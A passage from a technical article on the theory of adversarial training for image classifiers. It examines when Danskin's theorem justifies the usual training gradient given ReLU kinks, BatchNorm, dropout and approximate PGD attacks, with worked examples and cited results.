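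They held the perturbed images fixed when computing the curvature, so the measurement leaves out the kinks that arise when the attack moves. Their result also seems to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, who found that curvature at the end of training increased with ε. The loss function may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks once a network fits its training images with high confidence. Ordinary training reaches that point, but adversarial training often does not. The 2026 experiments used squared error, whose curvature does not shrink with confidence in this way.

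The choice of optimiser makes a larger difference than any of these remedies. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD with three alternatives. AdamW rescales each weight's step using the size of that weight's past gradients. Muon changes the update of each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in all directions. SAM shifts the weights slightly to increase the loss and computes the gradient there, which requires a second backward pass. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training. The first two networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, and the third on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

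| Optimiser | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer (ViT-B), CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 44.1 → 37.2 | 31.0 → 26.2 | 22.2 → 8.4 |
| AdamW | 42.5 → 41.4 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 7.6 → 7.3 |
| Muon | 46.7 → 43.8 | 30.4 → 19.9 | 19.0 → 9.3 |
| SAM | 46.1 → 46.2 | 28.1 → 28.5 | not tested |

AdamW nearly failed on the transformer, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. All four optimisers use the same kind of gradient, computed with the perturbation held fixed, so a valid subgradient alone doesn't ensure a good result. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's convergence rate is for plain subgradient steps and doesn't apply directly to AdamW or Muon. Limited tuning may explain some of the gaps between optimisers, especially on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues had to use much smaller step sizes for AdamW and Muon than for SGD.

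The fall from the best checkpoint to the last is called robust overfitting. *ExGrad* (2026) reports the same pattern for standard PGD training, where accuracy under 20-step PGD drops markedly after epoch 100. Training reuses the same images, so the sampled gradients are unbiased for the average robust loss over the training set, not over new images. An optimiser can therefore keep lowering ρ on the training images while the network becomes less robust on others. This seems to have happened to the Wide ResNet trained with SGD, which lost seven points of robust accuracy while its accuracy on clean test images rose from 80.0% to 82.5%.

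## Which parts of a real network break the theorem's assumptions?

Danskin's theorem requires the gradient ∇θg(θ, δ) to change continuously with θ and δ, and the guarantees for weakly convex losses require stronger conditions. Most image networks break both requirements because they contain ReLU units and often max-pooling layers. BatchNorm and dropout, which are also common, leave the gradient continuous but change the loss to which the theorem applies.

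A ReLU unit outputs relu(z) = max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The slope of relu is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, so the gradient of the loss can jump when z crosses zero. A max-pooling layer replaces a small group of values with the largest one, and its gradient jumps when a different value becomes the largest. The derivative doesn't exist at these points, but software has to return some number. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) reports that the libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all set relu'(0) to 0.

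Danskin's formula still holds at θ if none of the worst perturbations there lie on kinks, even if the loss has kinks elsewhere. The theorem's proof uses the gradient only at weights near θ and perturbations near a maximiser, so it is enough for the gradient to be continuous around every maximiser at θ.

Mądry and colleagues argue that training never meets these kinks because they have measure zero. This is reasonable for a fixed input, but in adversarial training the attack chooses the input based on the current weights, and it can choose one at a kink every time.

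### A worst perturbation on a kink

Take a single weight θ, let S be the interval from −1 to 1, and let

g(θ, δ) = δ − 2·relu(δ − θ)

For θ between −1 and 1, the loss rises with slope 1 until δ reaches θ and then falls with slope −1. The only maximiser is δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ, which has slope 1.

The training loop holds δ fixed and differentiates with respect to θ. The first term doesn't contain θ, and the second contributes 2·relu'(δ − θ), which is 2·relu'(0) = 0 at the maximiser. The software therefore returns a gradient of 0 for every θ in the interval. Training that started there would leave θ unchanged, although a smaller θ would lower the robust loss.

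The kinks have measure zero here because they occur only where δ = θ, which is a diagonal line with no area in the square of all pairs (θ, δ). A random pair would miss this line, but an exact attack sets δ = θ for every weight θ.

No single value of relu'(0) gives the correct slope for every loss. Setting it to 1/2 works in this example, but the loss δ − 3·relu(δ − θ) has the same maximiser and the same φ, and there the correct slope requires 1/3. The computed slope can even depend on how a programmer writes the loss. The first example can also be written as θ − |δ − θ|, which gives the correct slope of 1 if the software sets the derivative of the absolute value at zero to 0.

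Maximisation moves δ towards kinks that form a peak, like the one in −|δ|, and away from those that form a valley, like the one in |δ|. A ReLU unit can produce a peak when the loss falls as the unit's output grows. Max-pooling produces one when the attacker wants to reduce the pooled value. The attacker pushes down the largest value until it ties with the next, and then has to push down both. For example, let g(θ, δ) = −max(θ + δ, −δ) on the same S. For θ between −2 and 2, the worst perturbation is δ = −θ/2, where the two values tie, and φ(θ) = −θ/2. Software that passes the gradient to only one of the tied values returns −1 or 0, but the true slope of φ is −1/2.

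Training can also adjust the weights so that the worst perturbation puts a unit at its kink. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust networks for handwritten digits used only 3 of its 32 filters, each reduced to a threshold relu(αx − β) on one pixel value x. Such a unit outputs zero for a dark pixel unless the attacker can raise the pixel above β/α. Suppose the loss also penalizes a higher threshold, as in relu(δ − β) + β/2 with δ between 0 and ε. The robust loss is then relu(ε − β) + β/2, which is smallest at β = ε, where the largest perturbation brings the unit exactly to its kink.

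An attack with a finite number of steps rarely lands exactly on a peak. In the first example, PGD with small sign steps jumps back and forth across δ = θ, and the gradient with respect to θ is 0 or 2 depending on the side where it stops. From random starting points, it stops on each side about half the time, so the gradient averages about 1, the correct value. Training would then move in the right direction on average, with extra noise. For δ − 3·relu(δ − θ), the gradient is 0 or 3 about equally often, so it averages about 1.5 instead of 1, and smaller attack steps do not reduce this error.

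Nobody seems to have measured how often the worst perturbations of trained networks lie on kinks, but checking which pixels change by the full ±ε gives some indication. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss always increases with the difference between the two scores, and in a ReLU network that difference is piecewise linear in the input. So if a pixel's change is strictly between −ε and ε at a maximiser over an ℓ∞ ball, either the maximiser lies on a kink or small changes to that pixel have no effect on the loss. An attack that changes every pixel by the full ±ε ends at a corner of S, which would lie on a kink only by coincidence.

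### Recovering the slope

The correct slope comes from the gradient with respect to θ and δ together. In the first example, the loss is δ on one side of the kink and 2θ − δ on the other, so the joint gradients are (0, 1) and (2, −1). If θ increases by a small t, the maximiser also moves by t, and both gradients give a rise of t in the loss. With (0, 1), the whole rise comes from the movement of δ, which the training loop leaves out. This indirect effect is zero for a smooth loss but can be nonzero at a kink.

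The average of the two joint gradients is (1, 0). Its second entry is zero, so the movement of δ contributes nothing, and its first entry is the true slope. The same method works for the other examples, with different weights in the average.

| Loss | Slope of φ | Gradient with δ held fixed, on each side | Average whose δ-part is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ − 2·relu(δ − θ) | 1 | 0 or 2 | ½(0, 1) + ½(2, −1) = (1, 0) |
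| δ − 3·relu(δ − θ) | 1 | 0 or 3 | ⅔(0, 1) + ⅓(3, −2) = (1, 0) |
| −max(θ + δ, −δ) | −½ | −1 or 0 | ½(−1, −1) + ½(0, 1) = (−½, 0) |

An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient, not just its sign, finds these weights without extra work. For the second loss, it moves up by α below the kink and down by 2α above it, so in the long run a third of its steps are above the kink. The gradient with respect to θ, averaged over all the attack steps, is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Ordinary adversarial training, however, uses only the perturbation from the last step.

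### Subgradient methods on tame functions

Even without an attack, the loss of a ReLU network need not be weakly convex. A single ReLU unit with input 1 and target output 1 has squared error (1 − relu(θ))². At θ = 0 its slope jumps from 0 down to −2, which weak convexity rules out.

*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) proves a guarantee that covers such losses. The simplest tame functions are the semialgebraic ones, whose graphs are described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU, max-pooling, matrix multiplication and squared error are all semialgebraic. Cross-entropy also needs exponentials and logarithms, which belong to a larger class of "definable" functions with similar properties. In one dimension, a definable set is a finite union of points and intervals, so the sine function on the whole line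 is not definable, because it has infinitely many separate zeros.

For a locally Lipschitz function in this class, every limit point of the stochastic subgradient method is almost surely stationary if the weights stay bounded and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. This result gives no rate of convergence.

The proof compares training with a continuous path that always moves against some subgradient. On a tame function, the loss falls along such a path at a rate equal to the squared length of the shortest subgradient. The path moves against this shortest subgradient at almost every moment, so with small steps, SGD approximately follows the direction that DDi finds by solving a quadratic problem.

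The maximum of a definable function over a norm ball is itself definable, so the theorem also covers the average robust loss over a finite training set. But the theorem requires Clarke subgradients of that loss, and in the ReLU example the software returns 0 where the only subgradient is 1.

### Conservative gradients

Backpropagation, the algorithm that libraries use to compute gradients, can produce this error even without any maximisation. The function relu(t) − relu(−t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at t = 0 if the library sets relu'(0) = 0.

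To describe what the software does compute, Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, introduced a weaker kind of derivative. A conservative gradient of a function f gives each θ a nonempty set of vectors D(θ). The sets must be bounded near each point, and limits of their vectors must belong to the set at the limit point. The main requirement is that if θ(s) moves along any sufficiently regular path, then at almost every s

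d/ds f(θ(s)) = v·θ'(s) for every v in D(θ(s))

For f(t) = t, we can let D contain both 0 and 1 at t = 0 and only 1 elsewhere. A path that crosses zero spends no time there, so the wrong value, 0, doesn't matter. If a path rests at zero, its velocity is zero, so multiplying it by either value gives the correct rate of change, which is zero.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative gradient equals the ordinary gradient at almost all points. They also prove that conservative gradients obey the chain rule, which Clarke subgradients can violate, so backpropagation through a network's layers returns an element of a conservative gradient. If the weights stay bounded and the step sizes shrink suitably, minibatch SGD with these vectors approaches points where zero lies in the convex hull of the conservative gradient.

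Their result gives the measure-zero argument a sound basis for ordinary training, but even ordinary training can meet a kink. Bolte and Pauwels sampled networks with random weights and no constant terms, and in some of them a ReLU unit received exactly zero with substantial probability. With three units per layer, for example, each layer has a one-in-eight chance that all its units are inactive, in which case every later unit receives exactly zero. Backpropagation still returns the true gradient at almost all weights.

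Rounding makes the input to a ReLU exactly zero more often than it would be in exact arithmetic. Bertoin and colleagues trained two identical networks on the same batches of handwritten digits, setting relu'(0) to 0 in one and to 1 in the other. In exact arithmetic, this choice would have no effect with probability one. At 32-bit precision, the weights were identical until step 65, when a unit's input was exactly zero, and then they diverged. In a separate test on networks with random weights, the choice changed at least one gradient in 40% of networks at 32 bits, in all of them at 16 bits and in none at 64 bits. Test accuracy fell as relu'(0) moved away from 0, though BatchNorm greatly reduced the effect.

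### The conservative gradient of a maximum

Pauwels (2021), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, asked which formula gives a conservative gradient for φ. One candidate is the envelope formula, which the training loop follows. It collects the subgradients of g with respect to θ at each maximiser, holding δ fixed. The formula fails for g = −|θ − δ|. The maximum over δ is zero for every θ, so a conservative gradient must equal 0 almost everywhere, but the formula allows any slope from −1 to 1 at every θ. The ReLU example above is the same function with θ added.

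The formula that Pauwels proves valid uses joint subgradients:

D(θ) = convex hull of { u : (u, 0) ∈ ∂g(θ, δ) for some δ ∈ M(θ) }

Here ∂g is the Clarke subdifferential of g, taken jointly in θ and δ. The zero in the second position is the condition used in the table above. If g is definable and locally Lipschitz, and the maximisers exist and stay bounded near each θ, then D is a conservative gradient for φ.

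D can still contain wrong slopes at exceptional weights. In a simplified version of one of Pauwels's examples, S is the interval [0, 1] and g(θ, δ) = −δ|θ|. The attacker can always choose δ = 0, so φ is zero everywhere and its slope is always 0. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser, and the formula allows any u between −1 and 1. At all other weights, it gives the correct slope.

The formula leads to a training algorithm called the ridge method. At each step, it finds an exact maximiser, chooses a u with (u, 0) in the joint subdifferential there, and moves the weights against u. If the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and the weights stay bounded, then the robust loss converges and zero belongs to D(θ) at every limit point of the weights. Like the theorem of Davis and colleagues, this result gives no convergence rate. It also does not cover random batches, and it requires a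 global maximum at every step.

Pauwels's theorem assumes that δ can range over the whole space. Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré (2026), in *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness*, extend it to constrained problems under a condition that norm balls with positive ε satisfy. For an ℓ∞ ball, the δ-part of the joint subgradient must be zero for pixels strictly inside their limits, but may point out of S for pixels at their limits. If g is smooth around the maximiser, the usual gradient with δ held fixed meets this requirement. The training loop is therefore correct for ReLU networks when the attack finds an exact maximiser away from the kinks. If the maximiser is on a kink, the loop may need an average of several joint gradients.

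The definability assumption is not just a convenience. Pauwels constructs a counterexample from a fractal set C in the plane. Start with a square of side 1, replace it with four squares of side 1/4, and repeat this in each of them forever. The squares are arranged so that every vertical line with θ between 0 and 1 still meets C. Now let

g(θ, δ) = θ − 2·(distance from (θ, δ) to C)

The attacker maximises the loss by choosing a point of C, so φ(θ) = θ. But on C, the Clarke subdifferential of the distance contains every vector of length at most 1. The formula therefore allows any slope from −1 to 3, including 0, and the ridge method can stay at any starting θ. The function g has a conservative gradient, but that alone is not enough to make the formula valid. The formula fails because the maximiser moves up and down an infinite total distance as θ goes from 0 to 1.

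A function built from ReLU units, max-pooling and cross-entropy cannot behave like this. Conservative gradients also exist outside the definable class. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) shows that they exist for continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces, even if the regions separating the pieces are irregular.

### Smooth activations

We can meet Danskin's condition more simply by replacing ReLU with a smooth function and max-pooling with an average. One such function is softplus, (1/α)·log(1 + exp(αz)), which approaches ReLU as α grows. If we use it in the first example, the maximiser is still δ = θ. The slope of softplus at zero is 1/2, so the gradient with respect to θ is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is correct for every α. With a factor of 3 instead of 2, the maximiser moves to the point where the slope of softplus is 1/3, and the gradient is again 1.

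A very sharp softplus satisfies the theorem's assumptions but helps little if the attack is imprecise. Suppose the attack stops 0.05 above the maximiser in the first example. With α = 5 the gradient is 1.12, close to the true slope of 1, but with α = 100 it is 1.99, almost the same as with ReLU.

Smooth activations seem to improve robustness. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced ReLU with smooth approximations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3% without extra computation, and accuracy on clean images rose by 0.9%. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also found higher clean and robust accuracy after replacing ReLU with CeLU, which has a continuous slope. According to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), an earlier study of training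 settings reached the same conclusion about smooth activations.

Meeting Danskin's condition may not be the reason for these gains. A smooth activation also gives the attack better gradients with respect to the input, so the network trains on harder examples, and *Smooth Adversarial Training* gives this as one of its two reasons for using smooth activations. CeLU units also still pass gradients when their inputs are negative.

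Robustness also seems to depend on how sharply the activation function bends. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks with three families of smooth activations, including softplus, and varied the largest second derivative, which measures this sharpness. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this value was between about 4 and 10, and lower above and below that range. The pattern held for two architectures, three training methods and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though they trained only one network per setting.

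All these activations satisfy Danskin's condition, so the theorem cannot explain why some work better than others. The best ones are fairly close to ReLU. The popular activation SiLU, z/(1 + exp(−z)), has a largest second derivative of only 0.5, so the best range corresponds to versions of SiLU that are 8 to 20 times as sharp. Yu, Su and Zhu suggest that gentler functions limit what the network can represent. They measured greater curvature of the loss with respect to the weights for sharper functions, and others have linked such curvature to poorer results on new data.

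### BatchNorm

BatchNorm's rescaling is smooth because a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. But perturbing one image changes the batch's mean and variance, which changes the loss on every other image. In a batch of n images, the loss on image i therefore has the form gᵢ(θ, δ₁, …, δₙ), so the robust loss no longer splits into a separate maximum for each image.

Danskin's theorem still applies if we treat all the perturbations as one:

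Φ(θ) = max { (1/n)·[g₁(θ, δ₁, …, δₙ) + … + gₙ(θ, δ₁, …, δₙ)] : every δᵢ ∈ S }

An attack that follows the gradient of the batch's total loss tries to solve this joint problem. If the maximiser is unique and the attack finds it, the usual weight gradient is the gradient of Φ. SGD then minimises the average of Φ over random batches. This average depends on the batch size and generally differs from ρ.

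After training, BatchNorm normally uses stored averages instead of batch averages, so each image again has its own loss. This change can expose a weakness that was hidden during training. Suppose a batch has two images of the same class, each with a single feature whose clean value is 0. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 1, and the loss on an image is minus its feature after BatchNorm, simplified here to subtracting the average. During training, the two normalised features always add up to zero, so the two losses cancel and the average loss is 0 whatever the attacker does. After training, with a stored average of 0, the attacker can raise the average loss to 1 by lowering both features by 1. Larger batches with mixed classes should weaken this cancellation.

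Some programs run batch normalization with stored averages during the attack and with batch averages during the weight update. The attacker can then treat each image independently, but Danskin's theorem does not apply because the perturbation maximises one function and the weight gradient comes from another.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero on each forward pass during training, so the loss g(θ, δ, z) also depends on a random mask z. We can then define the robust loss in two ways, depending on whether the attacker knows the mask:

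E[max over δ of g(θ, δ, z)] ≥ max over δ of E[g(θ, δ, z)]

The attacker can choose a different δ for each mask on the left side but must use one δ for all masks on the right. For example, let two units output δ and −δ, let the loss be their sum, and let S be the interval [−1, 1]. Dropout keeps each unit with probability 1/2 and doubles the output of those it keeps. Half the time it keeps exactly one unit, and an attacker who knows the mask can then reach a loss of 2. Otherwise the loss is 0, so the left side is 1. The right side is 0 because the loss averaged over masks is 0 for every δ. The full network used after training also has a loss of 0 for every δ.

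Danskin's theorem can justify training on either loss, but each needs the masks handled differently. For the left side, the program must use the same mask throughout the attack and the weight update. For the right side, the attack must maximise the average loss over masks, for example by taking many small steps and drawing a new mask at each one. The weight update then needs a new mask, independent of the perturbation, to give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. If the program attacks under one fixed mask and updates the weights under another, the perturbation generally maximises neither the loss under the second mask nor the average loss.

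## What happens when the attack finds only an approximate maximum?

PGD takes a fixed number of steps and returns the perturbation where it stops. The loss there is usually high, but nothing proves that S contains no worse perturbation. Write δ̂ for the perturbation that an attack returns, and let its shortfall e be the gap to the robust loss:

e = φ(θ) − g(θ, δ̂)

Danskin's theorem applies only when the attack finds an exact maximum (e = 0). For deep networks, some shortfall is hard to avoid. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient attack can find it for every such network.

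A small shortfall can reverse the gradient. Let S contain two perturbations with losses

g(θ, δ₁) = 1 + θ and g(θ, δ₂) = 0.99 − θ

At θ = 0, δ₁ is the only maximiser, so φ is differentiable there and its gradient is 1. An attack that returns δ₂ reaches 99% of the maximum, but the loss gradient with respect to θ at δ₂ is −1. A gradient descent step of size η using this gradient moves θ to η and raises the robust loss from 1 to 1 + η. Unlike earlier counterexamples, this one doesn't need an exact tie between maximisers.

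The error matters little in this example, however, because the minimum of φ is 0.995, at θ = −0.005, so even a perfect attack could have led to an improvement of only 0.005. The error also can't continue for long if the attack always comes within 0.01 of the maximum. Once θ is positive, δ₂ is more than 0.01 below the maximum, so the attack has to return δ₁, and the next step moves θ back down.

### What a bounded shortfall guarantees

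The same holds in general when g is convex in θ. Let v be the gradient of g with respect to θ at the returned perturbation δ̂. For any other weights θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v·(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) − e + v·(θ′ − θ)

This is the subgradient inequality with an error of e, and a vector that satisfies it is an e-subgradient of φ at θ. In the example, v = −1 and e = 0.01, so the inequality becomes φ(θ′) ≥ 0.99 − θ′. This is true because the right side is the loss at δ₂.

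The distance argument for subgradient steps still works if φ(θ) − φ(θ*) is replaced by φ(θ) − φ(θ*) − e, where e is the attack's shortfall. The weights still move closer to a minimiser θ* if the robust loss is more than e above its minimum and the step is small enough. Over T steps, the earlier bound on the lowest robust loss reached increases by the average shortfall. An attack that is 0.01 short on average therefore raises the bound by 0.01, even if it gives a badly wrong direction at some steps. The same bound holds for the average loss ρ if e is the average shortfall over the training examples. If the attack falls short by 1 on one example in a hundred and is exact on the others, the bound again rises by at most 0.01.

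For networks, g isn't convex in θ. If g is ℓ-smooth in θ, the inequality with error e still holds with the extra term −(ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² on the right, as it did for exact maximisers.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use this inequality to extend Davis and Drusvyatskiy's proof to approximate maximisation. They assume that the shortfall is at most e at every step and that the gradients of g are never longer than G. With step size η = a/√(T+1), for any positive constant a, and weights θ̄ picked at random from the run,

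E‖∇φ_λ(θ̄)‖² ≤ 2(Δ + ℓG²a²) / (a√(T+1)) + 4ℓe

Here φ_λ is the Moreau envelope with λ = 1/(2ℓ), and Δ is the envelope's initial height above the minimum of φ. The first term shrinks as training continues but the second doesn't, so the bound on the length of the envelope's gradient levels off at about 2√(ℓe).

Because of the square root, a small shortfall can cause a larger error in the gradient than in the loss. Suppose S contains two perturbations with losses θ²/2 and 0, so that ℓ = 1 and φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = √(2e), an attack with shortfall e may return the second perturbation, whose gradient is zero, and training stops. If e = 0.01, the robust loss is 0.01 above its minimum, but its slope is 0.14. Reducing that slope tenfold would require a shortfall a hundred times smaller.

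These guarantees require an upper bound on e, which PGD does not provide. The loss at any perturbation is a lower bound on φ, so comparing PGD with a stronger attack gives only a lower bound on how far PGD fell short.

### When only one perturbation can be worst

The gradient itself is reliable if g is strongly concave in δ. This means that, for some μ > 0, the graph of g as a function of δ lies below each of its tangent planes by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. Suppose that S is convex. At a maximiser δ*, the tangent plane doesn't rise in any direction that leads into S, so

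g(θ, δ̂) ≤ φ(θ) − (μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖²

The maximiser δ* is therefore unique, and an attack with shortfall e ends within √(2e/μ) of it. If the gradient of g with respect to θ changes by at most K per unit change in δ, the error in the training gradient is at most K√(2e/μ).

The earlier example g(θ, δ) = δ − θδ²/2 is strongly concave in δ, with μ = 1 at θ = 1, where its maximum is 0.5 at δ* = 1. An attack that stops at δ = 0.9 reaches a loss of 0.495, which is 1% short, as in the example with two peaks. The gradient in θ is −0.405 instead of −0.5, so it has the correct sign and an error of 19%.

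Strong concavity also makes φ smooth, because the worst perturbation can't jump when the weights change slightly. The perturbation moves by at most K/μ times the change in the weights, and the gradient of φ changes by at most (ℓ + K²/μ) times that change in the weights.

### A price on perturbations

The loss of a network is not concave in its input, but Sinha and colleagues make the attacker's problem concave by adding a penalty. Instead of forbidding perturbations larger than ε, they let the attacker choose any δ and charge for its size:

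φ_γ(θ) = sup over δ of { g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² }

Suppose the gradient of g with respect to δ changes by at most B per unit of distance. Then g curves upwards by at most B, while subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of γ. If γ is greater than B, g minus the penalty is strongly concave with μ = γ − B, and gradient ascent approaches the unique maximiser at a geometric rate.

The penalty smooths the kink in an earlier counterexample. With g(θ, δ) = θδ and δ limited to [−1, 1], the robust loss was |θ|. With the penalty in place of the limit, the attacker chooses δ = θ/γ, and the loss becomes φ_γ(θ) = θ²/(2γ), which is smooth everywhere.

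For losses that are nonconvex in θ, they prove that SGD reaches weights where the average squared gradient of the penalised loss is at most a term of order 1/√T plus 2K²e/(γ − B). The second term is the square of the gradient error derived above, and further training does not remove it.

The quadratic penalty can be interpreted as a transport cost. The attacker moves the data distribution, and the Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another. If the cost of moving a point is the squared distance it moves, the largest expected loss under a limit r on the average cost is the minimum of γr/2 + E[φ_γ(θ)] over γ ≥ 0. Any such γ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and Sinha and colleagues use this bound as a certificate of robustness.

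This guarantee applies to a different attacker, one with a limit on the average cost of its changes. It can change some images a lot if it changes others only a little, whereas ρ limits the change to each image separately. A γ large enough for concavity also corresponds to a weak attacker, and the paper claims only small to moderate robustness. Because the theory also requires smooth activations, the paper recommends ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. It reports that its training method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other adversarial methods.

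### Measuring the attack's convergence

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the norm ball and measure how nearly the attack has converged. Their first-order stationary condition, FOSC, is

c(δ̂) = max over δ in S of (δ − δ̂)·∇δg(θ, δ̂)

which is the largest increase in loss that the linear approximation at δ̂ predicts within S. For the ℓ∞ ball it has a formula,

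c(δ̂) = ε‖∇δg‖₁ − δ̂·∇δg

so it costs only one input gradient. It is zero when every pixel with a nonzero derivative is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. For a loss that is concave in δ, the linear approximation is never too low, so c(δ̂) is an upper bound on the shortfall.

Their theorem assumes strong concavity, smoothness and bounded noise, and has almost the same form as that of Sinha and colleagues. It bounds the average squared gradient of the robust loss by a term of order 1/√T plus 2K²c/μ, where c is the largest FOSC that the attack allows.

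The assumption of strong concavity is hard to defend here. Wang and colleagues support it by citing the work on transport penalties, but in that work the penalty supplies the concavity, and a norm ball adds no curvature. In a ReLU network the assumption is false. The scores are piecewise linear in the input and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex in δ on each linear piece and can't be strongly concave there. Without concavity, a FOSC of zero shows only that δ̂ is stationary, so δ̂ could be a local maximum with lower loss than the global maximum. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021), in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, use the same quantity under its older name, the Frank-Wolfe gap, and state that it is zero exactly at stationary points.

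FOSC still proved useful in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks of different step sizes. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks and FOSC values more concentrated near zero. The loss was distributed almost identically for all step sizes, so it could not be used to tell which attacks had converged well.

They also found that accurate attacks matter mainly late in training. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network became more robust. The convex bound helps to explain why weak attacks do little harm at first, but not why they improved robustness. A shortfall of e can spoil progress only when the robust loss is within about e of its minimum, and early in training the loss is much higher.

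Their training method therefore stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which decreases from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. With the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by 2.9 points to 48.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 2.3 points to 85.0%. Under a PGD attack on a different loss, the gain was only half a point, from 46.8% to 47.3%.

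### Differentiating through the attack

When the attack stops early, the indirect effect of θ through δ̂ is no longer zero. A program could include this effect by differentiating through every attack step. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) compares the gradient that includes the effect with the one that leaves it out. The paper studies minimisation, but changing signs gives the same results for a maximum.

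Suppose the inner problem is smooth and strongly concave, its maximiser lies in the interior of S, and each step of gradient ascent multiplies the distance to the maximiser by at most κ < 1. After t steps, the gradient with δ held fixed has an error of order κᵗ, in proportion to the remaining distance. Differentiating through the steps reduces the error to order tκ²ᵗ, because the indirect term cancels the first-order part. The factor t appears because the derivative of δ̂ with respect to θ converges more slowly than δ̂ itself.

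The example g(θ, δ) = δ − θδ²/2 shows both rates. The attack starts at δ = 0 and each step adds half the gradient with respect to δ, so κ = 1/2 at θ = 1. The true gradient of φ there is −0.5, and the table gives the size of the error.

| Attack steps | Error with δ held fixed | Error when differentiating through the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.00013 |

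For the same number of steps, differentiating through the attack is more accurate. But it typically takes two to three times as much computation and usually has to keep every intermediate result in memory. The same computation would allow at least twice as many steps with δ held fixed. In the table, eight steps with δ fixed give an error of 0.0039, compared with 0.018 for four steps with differentiation. Ablin and colleagues therefore recommend holding the inner solution fixed when the inner algorithm converges geometrically.

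The recommendation changes if convergence is slow. On a class of problems without strong convexity, the error with the inner solution held fixed falls like a power of the number of steps t, and differentiating through the steps doubles the exponent. Taking two or three times as many steps can't make up for that, so differentiating through them is better if there is enough memory.

For PGD with sign steps, the usual attack on images, differentiating through the attack gives exactly the same gradient as holding δ̂ fixed. The derivative of a sign step, in PGD as in FGSM, is zero wherever it exists, so the final δ̂ is constant in θ between jumps. Away from those jumps, the training loop computes the true gradient of g(θ, δ̂(θ)), the loss under this particular attack, which can differ greatly from φ.

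The rate also doubles only if the attacker and the trainer use the same loss. If the attack maximises a different loss, holding δ̂ fixed omits a term that is nonzero even when the attacker finds its exact optimum.

### The argument from a smaller set

Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds local maxima at best, and they address this in their appendix. They consider a subset S′ of S on which the local maximum is also the global one. Danskin's theorem applies to S′, so a step against the gradient lowers the worst loss over S′. They conclude that training makes progress against an attacker restricted to S′.

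If S′ is small enough to exclude ties, the step lowers the maximum over S′ but may not lower φ. In the example with losses 1 + θ and 0.99 − θ, let S′ contain only δ₂. A step against the gradient at δ₂ lowers the worst loss over S′ but raises φ, the worst loss over S.

The argument would also justify training on any perturbation, because every perturbation is the global maximiser on the set that contains only that perturbation. Choosing S′ = {0} would show that ordinary training makes progress against an attacker who changes nothing, which is true but gives no protection. Progress also need not accumulate across steps, because S′ depends on where each attack ends. One step can lower the maximum over one subset, and the next can raise that maximum again while lowering the maximum over another.

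Jin and colleagues make this idea precise by defining a local minimax point. A pair (θ*, δ*) is one if δ* is a local maximum of the loss and, for every small enough radius, θ* is a local minimum of the largest loss over perturbations within that radius of δ*. They show that if the attacker's steps are fast enough relative to the trainer's, simultaneous gradient steps can settle stably only at local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This gives local attacks a meaningful target, but it may be the wrong one, because the global minimum of φ need not be a local minimax point.

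Their example is g(θ, δ) = 0.2θδ − cos δ. With δ between −4 and 4, φ has its minimum at θ = 0, where δ = π and δ = −π both maximize g. The gradients in θ at those points are about 0.63 and −0.63. An attack that always climbed the peak near π would make gradient descent keep lowering θ past the minimum, while the loss at the other peak rose. Random starting points avoid this at θ = 0 because they lead to each peak half the time, so the two gradients cancel on average.

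### A hundred thousand restarts

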